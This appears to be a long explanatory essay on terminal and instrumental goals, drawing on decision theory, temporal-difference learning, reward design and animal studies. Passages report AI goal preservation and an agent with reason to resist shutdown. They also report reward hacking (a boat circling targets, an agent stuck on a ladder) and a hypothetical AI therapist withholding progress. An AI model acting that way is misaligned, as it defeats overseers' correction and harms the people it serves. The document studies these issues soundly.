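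Savage called the simple analysis a small world and the fully detailed one the grand world. In a small world, the agent can list its possible actions, the possible states of the world, and the consequence of each action in each state. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives the example of a manufacturer who knows for certain that no other design for a can uses less tin. The designer of an aircraft's flight control system knows far too little about the conditions it will meet to have similar certainty. Binmore (2017) notes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory except in a small world.

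A utility function over cars doesn't show that the man wants a car for its own sake. The utility assigned to the convertible may be an expected utility, averaged over possible holidays and illnesses. As long as the simple analysis and the detailed one lead to the same choice, the man can use the simple one without knowing which of his goals are terminal.

A defender of terminal goals can reply that the grand world also has consequences, and that those really are final. Savage's theory assumes this, though he suspected that nobody could come close to describing a final consequence. His point therefore shows that a goal that looks terminal may be instrumental, but not that all such goals could be.

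### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

In the 1960s, Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that doesn't need final consequences. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains that this theory replaces Savage's acts and states with propositions, such as "It rains" and "I will pick up the pen". The propositions form a Boolean algebra, so the agent can combine them using "and", "or" and "not". Every proposition except a contradiction has a probability above zero and a desirability, which we can think of as how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true.

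The central rule is that a proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B can't both be true, then

Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose you are thinking of having a picnic. If you have it, there is a 70 per cent chance of dry weather. A dry picnic has a desirability of 10 and a wet one −5, so the picnic's desirability is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5), or 5.5.

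The 10 for a dry picnic is also an average. If it is dry, your friends are as likely to come as not, and the picnic is worth 12 with them and 8 without them.

| If you have the picnic | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| It is dry and your friends come | 0.35 | 12 |
| It is dry and your friends don't come | 0.35 | 8 |
| It is wet | 0.30 | −5 |
| **Average** | | **5.5** |

We could also divide the 12 possibilities by what your friends bring to eat, and then by how it tastes. An *atom* is a possibility too specific to divide further. Bolker's theorem assumes that the algebra is *atomless*, meaning that every possibility can be divided into more specific ones.

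A small model shows that this is consistent. In it, a number between 0 and 1 measures how well the picnic goes, and each proposition states that the number lies in a certain interval or in one of several intervals. An interval's probability is its length, and its desirability is its midpoint. The whole range has a desirability of 0.5, which is the average of 0.25 for its lower half and 0.75 for its upper half. The upper half's 0.75 is in turn the average of 0.625 and 0.875 for its own two halves. Every interval can be divided this way, so no proposition is completely specific, yet the agent prefers some propositions to others.

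The mathematics doesn't settle whether the exact numbers in an interval carry the real value or are only a convenient way to calculate it. An interval's midpoint is the average of the numbers in it, which suggests that the numbers are what matter, and the Radon–Nikodym theorem gives a similar underlying function for any agent that satisfies Bolker's axioms. But an exact number has zero probability in the model, so it isn't a possibility the agent can believe in or want.

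Another critic, the philosopher Isaac Levi, objected that the theory gives an agent probabilities for its own acts, which he thought made no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites replies by Joyce and Rabinowicz, who argue that these probabilities are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them.

### Demski's case against utility functions

The AI researcher Abram Demski uses this theory in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) to argue against the view that a rational agent has a computable utility function over complete physical descriptions of the universe. On that view, an agent that cared about beauty would need a utility function that could detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski prefers to start with whatever the agent can think about, so that tables and chairs are as basic as quarks. The agent then has to evaluate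 events but not whole worlds.

For example, an agent might get 10 units of utility if it ever pushes a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program could try to calculate the utility of a complete history by searching it for a push. If there isn't one, the search never ends, so this utility function isn't computable.

An agent that evaluates events can manage with probabilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it will never push the button, a 1/4 chance that it will push it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. If it doesn't push the button on the first day, the probability that it never will rises to 2/3, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days these figures are 4/5 and −6. (Such an agent would push the button immediately, as Demski notes, since that is worth 10.)

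According to a review published with Demski's post, rational agents may not need utility functions of this kind, and evaluating events may not make them easy to handle. For example, if the button went down only when a randomly chosen computer program finished running, no agent could compute the probability that it would ever go down.

Demski's agents can also be coherent without ever getting what they want. In more complicated versions of the problem, where waiting has some benefit, an agent could forever put off pushing the button while always believing that it would eventually push it. This agent resembles the undiscounted agent that waits forever at a fork, except that it has the terminal goal of somebody pushing the button.

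### Specific descriptions and later effects

In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the desirability of a state depends on the desirabilities of more specific descriptions of it, and the series of descriptions has no end. This doesn't make the state's value purely instrumental, because a purely instrumental agent values each state for what comes later, while these descriptions give more detail about the same state. If you have a picnic with friends, their company is part of the picnic, not something the picnic causes. You could want the picnic entirely for its own sake and still give it a desirability of 12, averaged over the forms it might take.

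The average can also include later effects. We could divide "a wet picnic" into cases where you catch a cold afterwards and cases where you don't. The formula treats the cold the same way as the food, so we can't tell from desirabilities which things an agent wants as means.

The formula doesn't make the general depend on the specific either. If you know that the picnic is worth 5.5 and that a dry one is worth 10, you can calculate that a wet one is worth (5.5 − 0.7 × 10)/0.3, or −5. Demski similarly says that the values of events have to agree with the values of their parts, but that we don't define one from the other. This is closer to Richardson's network of ends than to a chain in which each means gets its value from the next.

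For some propositions, more specific descriptions do coincide with later events. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles near some level, but chance determines which. An agent that cares only about this long-run share will value each situation at the long-run share it expects, which always equals the current share. The value is therefore 1/2 at the start, 2/3 if the first draw is red and 1/3 if it is blue. The average of 2/3 and 1/3 is 1/2, so the initial value comes entirely from what follows, and the same is true at every later step.

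This agent has preferences, since it would choose an urn with two red balls and one blue over an urn with one of each, but it doesn't want any particular draw for its own sake. A red draw is good only because it makes later red draws more likely. Any finite number of draws directly contributes nothing to the long-run average. The urn is therefore a better candidate for purely instrumental value than the picnic.

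But the agent seems to want a high long-run share of red for its own sake, just as the agent at the fork seemed to want a way of life. The new difficulty is that an agent that can think only about finite numbers of draws couldn't state this goal. Such an agent has a terminal goal if the goal only has to explain its preferences, but not if the agent has to be able to represent it. Requiring only explanation seems more natural for a designer who wants to predict what the agent will do, while requiring representation seems more natural for someone who wants to know what it is thinking.

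### Keeping a goal over time

These theorems describe an agent's preferences at a single time. An agent might have a terminal goal today and none tomorrow, and it isn't obvious that losing the goal would be irrational. Many writers on AI safety think that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep whatever terminal goal it has. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the usual example, an AI that wants to make paperclips and considers changing its goal to preserving ecosystems. The AI would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which is normally to keep its current goal.

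Southan, Ward and Semler reject this argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time. It can do everything the goal requires until it drops the goal, after which the goal requires nothing of it.

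The literature on practical reason contains a similar idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses someone who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. On a "wide-scope" view, rationality requires this person to intend the murder, give up the belief, or give up the intention to stay in power. Any of the three would make their attitudes consistent, so rationality doesn't require intending the murder in particular.

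In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic objects with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. The paper's reply is that means-rationality doesn't forbid her from setting herself up to fail at a goal she won't have when the failure happens. The critic answers that she is irrational because she neglects a necessary means, whether or not she later counts as having failed.

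The disagreement depends on which goal Marian uses to judge the future. Suppose she has a 90 per cent chance of finishing the wall if she keeps her goal. If she judges tomorrow by today's goal, keeping it scores 0.9 and losing it scores 0. If she judges each day by the goal she will have on that day, she could swap her goal for leaving the wall alone, which is certain to succeed and so scores 1. A commenter points out that an agent who judges in this second way would want to give itself very easy goals. Southan replies that the paper claims only that abandoning a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied, and doesn't assume that agents try to satisfy as many of their goals as possible.

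The critic seems right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue, rather than wanting to succeed at whatever they're trying to do. If nobody paints the wall, it won't be blue, whatever Marian wants by then. Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so can be rational, but denies that it is required. Another commenter suspects that a goal the agent doesn't mind losing isn't really a goal, because it lacks the force of a desire. Southan defines a goal more broadly, as anything an agent pursues for its own sake.

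In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with random desires, and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires. This is evidence for the tendency that Southan and colleagues deny, but the tendency need not hold for each goal separately. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, and the same is presumably true of goal preservation. An agent with two conflicting goals might achieve more of what it now wants by dropping one of them.

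Southan and colleagues' argument concerns agents that have terminal goals, so it doesn't show that an agent could do without them. Even if their critics are right, an agent indifferent to everything would have no reason to stay indifferent, because it would have no goal that a new one could frustrate. It wouldn't resist being given a terminal goal, though according to the critics' argument it would then have a reason to keep that goal.

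## How learned values depend on reward in simulations

The coherence theorems and the Bellman equation results describe agents whose preferences are already settled. An agent that learns from experience starts with guesses, and its values may be inconsistent for a long time while it improves them. In a simulation, we can give such an agent a reward, then remove it and see what happens to the values that depended on it.

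### Learning one estimate from another

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, uses the example of predicting how long a drive home will take. You leave the office expecting a journey of 30 minutes. After 20 minutes you come off the highway and expect to need 15 more, for a total of 35. Then you get stuck behind a slow truck and raise your estimate of the total to 40. You arrive after 43 minutes.

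You could learn from this by waiting until you got home and comparing each prediction with the real time, as *Monte Carlo* methods do. When you left the highway you expected 15 more minutes and needed 23, so you were wrong by 8. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead compares each prediction with the next one. It would start raising your 35-minute estimate for the whole trip towards 40 as soon as you met the truck. Correcting one estimate with another is called *bootstrapping*. It often speeds up learning because the agent can reuse what it knows. If you moved to a new office but still joined the highway at the same place, you would already have good estimates for the rest of the drive.

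After each step from a state s to a state s′, the simplest form of TD learning makes this update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the agent's current estimate of the value of s, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces this estimate. The reward for the step is r, the discount factor is γ, and V(s′) is the current estimate for the next state. The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of s, called the *target*. The bracket is the *TD error*, which is the target minus the old estimate. The *step size*, α, is the fraction of this error that the agent adds to the old estimate. If α is 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to the target.

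Suppose an agent repeatedly travels from A to B to C and then to an end state, whose value is always 0. It gets a reward of 1 on leaving C and nothing before that. With γ = 0.9, this has the same structure as the trip to buy chocolate, so the correct values of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The agent's estimates all start at 0, and its step size is 0.5. The agent makes three trips, and then we remove the reward.

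| Trip | Reward on leaving C | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.506 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.352 | 0.109 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.373 | 0.225 | 0.055 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.137 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.139 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

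On the first trip, only C's estimate changes, because the agent compares A and B with states it still values at 0. On the second trip, B's target is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and its estimate moves halfway to that target. A's estimate first changes on the third trip.

### When the reward stops

On the fourth trip the agent gets nothing for leaving C, and C's estimate falls by half, but the estimates for A and B rise. When the agent goes from B to C, it still values C at 0.875, so B's target is about 0.79, well above its old estimate of 0.45. A's estimate keeps rising until the sixth trip, when it is more than four times what it was when the reward stopped, and then starts to fall.

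This could affect what the agent chooses. Suppose that after each trip it could choose between going to A again and an alternative it values at 0.3. It would reject A after the third trip, even though every trip so far had been rewarded, and choose A after the fifth, sixth and seventh, even though the reward was already gone.

Part of this delay comes from the step size, since an agent that corrects only half of each error unlearns slowly. A Monte Carlo learner with the same step size would also need many trips to approach zero, but its estimates for all three states would halve on the fourth trip and every later trip. None would rise, because it compares each estimate with the reward it actually received. We can isolate the effect of bootstrapping by giving a TD learner the correct values and a step size of 1, so that it corrects every error in full. If we remove the reward, C falls to 0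 on the next trip, B on the second, and A on the third. A keeps its full value of 0.81 for two trips because its updates use B's estimate, which has not yet been corrected.

TD learning changes the estimate for a state only when the agent leaves that state, so an agent that never went back to A would value it at 0.101 for as long as its memory lasted. The driver in Yudkowsky's story put the car keys back as soon as the radio reported the earthquake, because he could work out that they no longer led to chocolate. The TD learner can't work this out because it stores only a number for each state, with no record of what leads to what or where the number came from.

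An agent that keeps pursuing something after the reward has stopped doesn't necessarily want it for its own sake, because its estimate of the thing's value may be out of date. The same problem affects experiments on *extinction*, the fading of an animal's learned behaviour once it no longer earns a reward. Observing the agent for longer can help, because an outdated value should eventually fade if the agent keeps testing it.

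The estimates fade in this example because the end state has a fixed value of 0, which gradually spreads back to the other states. A circle, such as going back and forth between eating and working, has no end state. If the agent gets no reward in the circle, discounting drives its estimates towards zero, but without discounting they needn't fade to zero. Suppose the agent begins with estimates of 1 for eating and 0 for working, from earlier experience. With γ = 1 and a step size of 0.5, eating falls to 0.5, working rises to 0.25, eating falls to 0.375, and both settle at 1/3. No further experience of the circle would change them. They are consistent purely instrumental values, but because they are equal, the agent can't use them to choose between eating and working.

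### Estimates that grow without any reward

So far the agent has stored a separate number for each state. When there are too many states for this, the agent has to calculate its estimates from a smaller set of shared numbers, called *weights*, as a neural network does. This is called *function approximation*. Because the weights are shared, correcting the estimate for one state can change the estimates for others.

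*TD Convergence* (2023) analyses a small example in which this fails badly. A state P leads to a state Q, and there is no reward, so both have a true value of 0. The agent has a single weight, w, and estimates the value of P as w and of Q as 2w. Both estimates would be correct if w were 0.

Suppose instead that w starts at 10, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The agent values P at 10 and Q at 20, so when it goes from P to Q, the target for P is 18. It closes a tenth of the gap by raising w to 10.8. But this also raises its estimate for Q to 21.6, so the gap on the next trip is 8.64 instead of 8. Each trip multiplies w by 1.08. After a hundred trips, w is about 22,000.

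This happens only if the agent keeps learning from the step into Q and not from what comes after it. If Q led straight to the end and the agent learned from that step too, it would find that no reward followed Q, and the correction would multiply w by 0.6, more than cancelling the factor of 1.08. *TD Convergence* traces the problem to how similarly the agent represents the two states. If the agent used a separate number for each state, raising its estimate for P would not change its estimate for Q.

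The best-known example comes from *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995). Its standard form has a centre state and six outer states, and again no reward. The agent visits all seven states equally often, but it is trying to learn the values for a different policy, which always goes to the centre and stays there. Learning about one policy while following another is called *off-policy* learning. It is often useful, for example when someone who drives home every day wants to predict how long it would take to walk.

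The agent has eight weights. It estimates the value of outer state i as 2wᵢ + w₈, and the value of the centre as w₇ + 2w₈. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (2023) points out that these formulas can represent the true values exactly, since setting every weight to 0 makes every estimate 0. In the usual demonstration, w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, so the agent initially values each outer state at 3 and the centre at 12.

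Under the policy that the agent is learning about, every state leads to the centre, so with a discount factor of 0.99, every state has a target of 0.99 × 12, or 11.88. The estimates for the six outer states are too low by 8.88, and the estimate for the centre is too high by only 0.12. All seven estimates depend on w₈, so six large corrections raise this weight and one small correction lowers it. If the agent applies the average of the seven corrections with a step size of 0.01, the outer states rise from 3 to about 3.13, but the centre rises from 12 to about 12.15. The gap between the outer states and the centre is now wider, so the next corrections are larger. The estimates grow without limit, and a smaller step size only slows this growth.

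*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the three ingredients as function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Removing any one of them stops the growth here:

- An agent with a table of separate values would correct each state without disturbing the rest.
- A Monte Carlo learner would compare its estimates with the reward that actually arrived, which is always 0.
- An agent that followed the policy it was learning about would spend nearly all its time at the centre, where the only correction is downwards.

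Giving up an ingredient has drawbacks, so researchers have also looked for algorithms that are stable with all three. One is TDC, short for TD with gradient correction, which adds a term that accounts for how each update changes the estimate for the next state. *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023) reports that, in 100 runs of Baird's example, TDC's error fell below 0.01 after 100,000 updates, while a version of ordinary TD learning diverged. *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion* (2025) reports that TDC's performance on this example depends heavily on the step size, and proposes a variant that is less sensitive to it.

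Baird's own solution was to adjust the estimates for both the earlier and later states so that they agree better. This method converges reliably but slowly, and sometimes to the wrong values. Suppose that half of all trips go through B, which gives a reward of 1, and half go through C, which gives none, and that the agent can't tell the two starting points apart. Ordinary TD learning correctly values B at 1 and C at 0, but Baird's method values them at 3/4 and 1/4 because that makes the step into each state less surprising. In effect, the later state gets some of its value from the earlier one, so an end can get value from its means as well as give value to them.

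Practical systems can have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that deep Q-networks, which are neural networks trained to estimate the value of actions, use all three ingredients and so are also at risk.

Baird's example shows that a learning system can come to value states highly without ever having received a reward, but not that it would be coherent in doing so. The agent values the outer states because they lead to the centre, and the centre because it leads to itself, which may make it look purely instrumental. However, its estimates never satisfy the Bellman equation, so they don't conflict with the proof that zero is the only consistent solution for a discounting agent with finitely many states. Its high values are a starting guess that a faulty learning method has magnified. If every weight began at 0, every TD error would be 0 and the estimates would never change.

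### Giving a means a reward of its own

When a reward is removed, the value learned from it fades if the agent keeps testing that value. If the means itself carries reward, its value persists because every visit confirms it. A designer can reward a means by mistake, as in Marklund and colleagues' three-state world, where the goal gives a reward of M but the agent can reach it only through an intermediate state that carries a penalty of 1.

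Their paper gives an exact definition of the mistake. Let r be the true reward, V the value of each state under the best policy, and r̂ the reward that the designer actually uses. Then r̂ *conflates* reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some positive c, some k, and some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At 1, the designer has simply used value as reward. The constants c and k are there because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best.

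The agent in this example doesn't discount future rewards, and it tries to maximise its average reward per step. Total reward would be infinite, so V measures how far the rewards that follow a state exceed the long-run average. Suppose M is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. The best policy makes the trip repeatedly and earns about 0.97 per step.

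| | True reward | Value, relative to the common state | Reward with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |
| **Average per step if the agent keeps making the trip** | 0.97 | | 1.02 |
| **Average per step if it stays at the intermediate state** | −1 | | 3.9 |

In the last column, the goal still has by far the largest reward, almost 100. But the agent can be there for at most one step in 102, because it then has to wait in the common state, so the goal adds less than 1 to its average reward. The agent can average 3.9 by staying at the intermediate state on every step, so it never leaves. In this example, a mixture with about 2 per cent value is enough to produce this behaviour.

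Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation can have this effect. Their proof uses an M above 9/β² and a chance of leaving the common state below β/3. For β = 0.05, M would have to be above 3,600, but the agent in the table already gets stuck when M is 100, so these conditions are stricter than necessary.

The agent in this example has a terminal goal that the designer cared about only as a means. If the goal state disappeared, the designer would lose interest in the intermediate state, but the agent would stay in it. Shaping would avoid this by cancelling the extra reward for staying put.

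Another safe choice is to reward each action by its *advantage*, which measures how much worse it is than the best action available. The best action scores 0 and any worse action scores below 0. In the example, staying at the intermediate state would score about −2 a step. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and others showing that this reward preserves the best policies in theory. In Knox's experiments, though, agents did poorly when the reward was a learned approximation of the advantage.

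### Learning a reward from human choices

When designers learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, the usual method assumes that people compare only the reward within each clip. Van Roy describes a robot on a grid whose only reward is for reaching a treasure. If the assumption were right, people would be indifferent between a clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure and one in which it moves away, as long as it doesn't reach the treasure in either. Real people would presumably prefer the first.

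Marklund and colleagues ask what the usual method learns if people in fact judge a clip by its reward *plus* the value of the state where it ends. They consider clips of a single step, and compare only clips that start in the same state. The proof has three steps:

1. Both clips include the same starting state, so its reward cancels out. People's choices then depend only on the difference in value between the two states where the clips end.
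2. The program assumes that people look only at reward, so it can explain the choices only by giving those two states rewards that differ by the same amount.
3. If a series of such comparisons connects every state to every other, the learned reward equals the value function everywhere, apart from a constant.

The method therefore recovers value instead of reward, which is the highest degree of conflation. In the three-state world, the learned rewards would be 0, 97.1 and 99.0, and the agent would again stay at the intermediate state. This happens under much weaker conditions than with slight conflation. With a 1 per cent chance of leaving the common state, the agent stays at the intermediate state whenever M is above about 1.01, which covers almost every case in which the trip is worth making.

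The theorem assumes unlimited data, and with a realistic amount a program could not estimate every difference in the example. People would choose the goal over the intermediate state about 88 per cent of the time, and a program could estimate that figure from a modest number of answers. But they would choose the intermediate state over the common state essentially every time, so no realistic number of answers would show whether the difference was 97 or, say, 20. The agent would get stuck with either number, so the practical conclusion still holds. With longer clips, the method learns some blend of reward and value instead of recovering value exactly, and Marklund and colleagues expect this to cause the same trouble.

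The evidence on how people judge clips is mixed. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that people judge unfinished behaviour by imagining how it will continue, and that their preference can reverse if they expect it to go badly. But it argues that they also consider what would have happened otherwise. They may prefer a decision that turned out worse if it would have gone well in most plausible alternatives. Mark Ho and colleagues found that people giving feedback often indicate how good an action is compared with the best one, which is closer to advantage than to value. If either account is right, scoring clips by reward plus value would be an improvement but wouldn't completely separate people's terminal goals from their instrumental ones.

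### Beyond the three-state world

Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in other worlds where high-reward states are hard to revisit and some high-value states are easy to revisit but have below-average reward. They haven't proved this in general. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real cases, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of true reward and value.

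The paper's evidence from larger simulations consists of individual cases. The agent that stopped at the top of the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* fits both conditions. It needs the key to complete the level, which according to the paper ends the game, but it can stand on the ladder forever. In another game, *Private Eye*, an agent with a learned reward walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped and just missed, which the paper attributes to a different fault, a reward for *almost* catching the suspect. Hand-written rewards have produced similar results. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course kept driving in circles to hit the same ones and never finished the lap. An agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its destination, and circled around it.

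The paper also describes two hypothetical cases with higher stakes. In the first, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder by helping them resist a compulsion, at first for a minute and then for longer. If training has taught it to treat each short success as an end, and a cured patient stops coming, it does best by never moving on to longer periods. A developer who noticed this would presumably correct it, but Marklund and colleagues point out that the therapist might then treat some other means as an end. In the second case, a person wants an agent to shut down, but the agent has learned to treat steps towards shutting down as rewarding in themselves, so it has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. This differs from the usual worry that an agent will avoid being switched off as a means to its other goals.

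## How animals and people come to want the means

In the three-state world, an agent pursues a means for its own sake because a designer has put reward in the wrong place. People seem to come to want means for their own sake without any designer. John Stuart Mill, in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of his *Utilitarianism* (1863), says that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", but that people associate it with what it buys and come to want it for itself. Mill also held that people desire only happiness, so he had to say that money becomes part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), thinks this contradicts Mill's view that happiness is pleasure, since coins aren't pleasures. Neither doubts that some people want money as more than a means.

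The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argues that adult motives generally develop this way. He describes a sailor who went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. Allport compares such a motive to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it. Schmidtz makes much the same claim about Kate, who took up surgery to have a career, but Allport's claim also covers motives that nobody chose.

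Allport's opponents traced every adult motive to a few inborn drives. If they were right, a desire for a means should disappear once the means stops serving the drive behind it. Allport thought the desire could survive as a terminal goal. Everyday examples don't settle this, because an opponent can always suggest a hidden purpose, as Freud did for misers' thrift. The two views are easier to test when an experimenter has set up the purpose and can remove it.

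The animal experiments that Allport cites are suggestive but weak. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. Rats trained on a long, difficult path kept using it "for a time" after they had learned a short one. Willard Olson twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears. A month after he began, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats still cleaned their ears far more than untreated rats did. The rats in these experiments may not have wanted the activity for its own sake. The ear cleaning could have been a tic, and a rat on the long path could have been slow to correct an old estimate of the path's value.

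William McDougall, one of the psychologists who believed in inborn drives, had a good objection to this kind of theory. If practice turned means into motives, our most practised skills should be our strongest motives, yet people usually walk and get dressed only for the sake of something else. Allport replied that a skill motivates us only while we are still mastering it. People learning to drive want to drive, for example, but once they are experienced they mostly want to get somewhere. Interests such as art and science last because nobody ever finishes them. This reply answers McDougall and also fits the miser, whose hoard is never complete. But it implies that repeated use alone doesn't turn a means into an end.

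### Chimpanzees that worked for poker chips

In 1936 John Wolfe published experiments with six young chimpanzees at Yale. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947) gives a popular account of the work. The chimpanzees learned to put white poker chips into a vending machine, which delivered a grape for each one. They had shown little interest in the chips before, but now they would lift heavy weights to earn them as readily as for grapes. When Wolfe first threw chips and brass slugs on the floor together, the chimpanzees grabbed both, but within a few days they ignored the slugs, which bought nothing.

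Wolfe then gave different chips different uses. A blue chip bought two grapes, a red one bought water, and a yellow one bought a ride home on the experimenter's back. Thirsty chimpanzees chose red chips over white and blue ones. One chimpanzee, Bula, ran to get a yellow chip when a white rat frightened her. Which chip an animal wanted depended on what it needed at the time, as one would expect if the chimpanzees wanted the chips only as means.

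In a study by Wolfe, a chimpanzee named Moos once earned 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an eighteen-pound handle. When he started with no chips, he almost always lifted it at least 100 times. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips first, he lifted it 13 times, and repeated tests gave the same result. If Moos had wanted chips for their own sake, as a miser wants coins, already having 30 would have given him no reason to slow down. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite this study and one John Cowles published in 1937 as evidence that chimpanzees respond similarly to tokens and to food.

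The best candidate for a miser in *Payday for Primates* is a capuchin monkey named Trader, who had learned to exchange coloured chips for food. He didn't eat bread, but he sometimes handed over the green chips that bought it. He also offered yellow chips, which bought nothing, usually just after he had eaten a lot of his favourite food. He doesn't seem to have been mistaken about what yellow chips would buy, because then he should have offered them when he was hungry too. Perhaps he enjoyed trading, but he was only one monkey, and he may have liked the attention or repeated a familiar routine.

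Animals can also misjudge what a token will buy. Beran and Parrish (2021), in *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*, describe a study in which ten capuchins chose between one token worth three pieces of food and several tokens worth one piece each. Four got as much food as they could. Another four preferred the three-piece token even to four or five single ones, and the last two preferred the larger number of tokens even when it bought less. These six overvalued some tokens, but probably because they were bad at adding up.

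Psychologists call a token or signal a *conditioned reinforcer* if it strengthens behaviour only because the animal has learned to associate it with something like food. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* mentions an early example in which B. F. Skinner paired a click with food and then found that rats would press a lever that produced the click but no food. The effect normally wears off if food never follows the click again, which suggests that the rats worked for the click because it had predicted food. A TD learner shows the same extinction when its reward stops.

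### Making the result worthless

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a more direct test than extinction of whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. They changed how much rats wanted the result, without giving them any new experience of the action:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also got a second kind of food, whatever they did.
2. With no lever available, the experimenters let the rats eat one of the foods and then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride, so that they came to dislike it. Half the rats learned to dislike the food they had worked for, and the other half learned to dislike the free food.
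3. The experimenters gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing. They counted how often each rat pressed.

The rats that had learned to dislike the food they worked for pressed less than the others. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. Pressing produced no food in the last step, so the rats couldn't have learned during that step that pressing led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food was now bad. Yudkowsky's driver could make this kind of inference, but a simple TD learner would have kept pressing.

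Psychologists call this *outcome devaluation*. An action that passes the test is *goal-directed*, and one that fails it is usually classed as a *habit*. Adams reported in 1982 that practice could turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the devaluation, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as they would have if they still liked the food. This change seems harder to produce in people, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018).

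Passing the test is strong evidence that an action was at least partly instrumental. Failing it is harder to interpret, because a rat that pressed a lever out of habit and a rat that had come to love pressing levers would both fail. One way to tell them apart is to see whether the animal will learn a *new* action to get the means. An animal that wanted the means for its own sake would have a reason to learn one, whereas a habit is only a response to familiar surroundings and gives the animal no reason to do anything new.

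In a 2005 experiment of this kind, John Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a signal predicted sugar, then used illness to make them dislike sugar. The rats still learned to press a lever that produced only the signal. This was more than habit, since they had not learned to press for sugar. But the signal need not have been a terminal goal. Nothing bad had ever followed it in the rats' experience, so any value they had stored for it would still have been high. To show that the rats wanted the signal for itself, an experiment would have to find that they kept working for it long after they had every chance to learn that it led to nothing else.

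### Dopamine and the value of a signal

Brain recordings suggest how a signal could acquire value. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reviewed recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, brain cells that release the chemical dopamine. At first the neurons fired in a burst when a monkey unexpectedly got juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired in response to the signal instead of the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due.

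This closely matches the TD error, which would be positive for the unexpected juice, zero for the predicted juice and negative for the missing juice. After training, the signal has the effect that the juice used to have, so the monkey could learn to value whatever comes before the signal. But if the juice stops coming, the drop in firing should gradually reduce the signal's value. On this account, dopamine makes means attractive only as long as they keep working, so it doesn't explain why a miser's love of money would be permanent.

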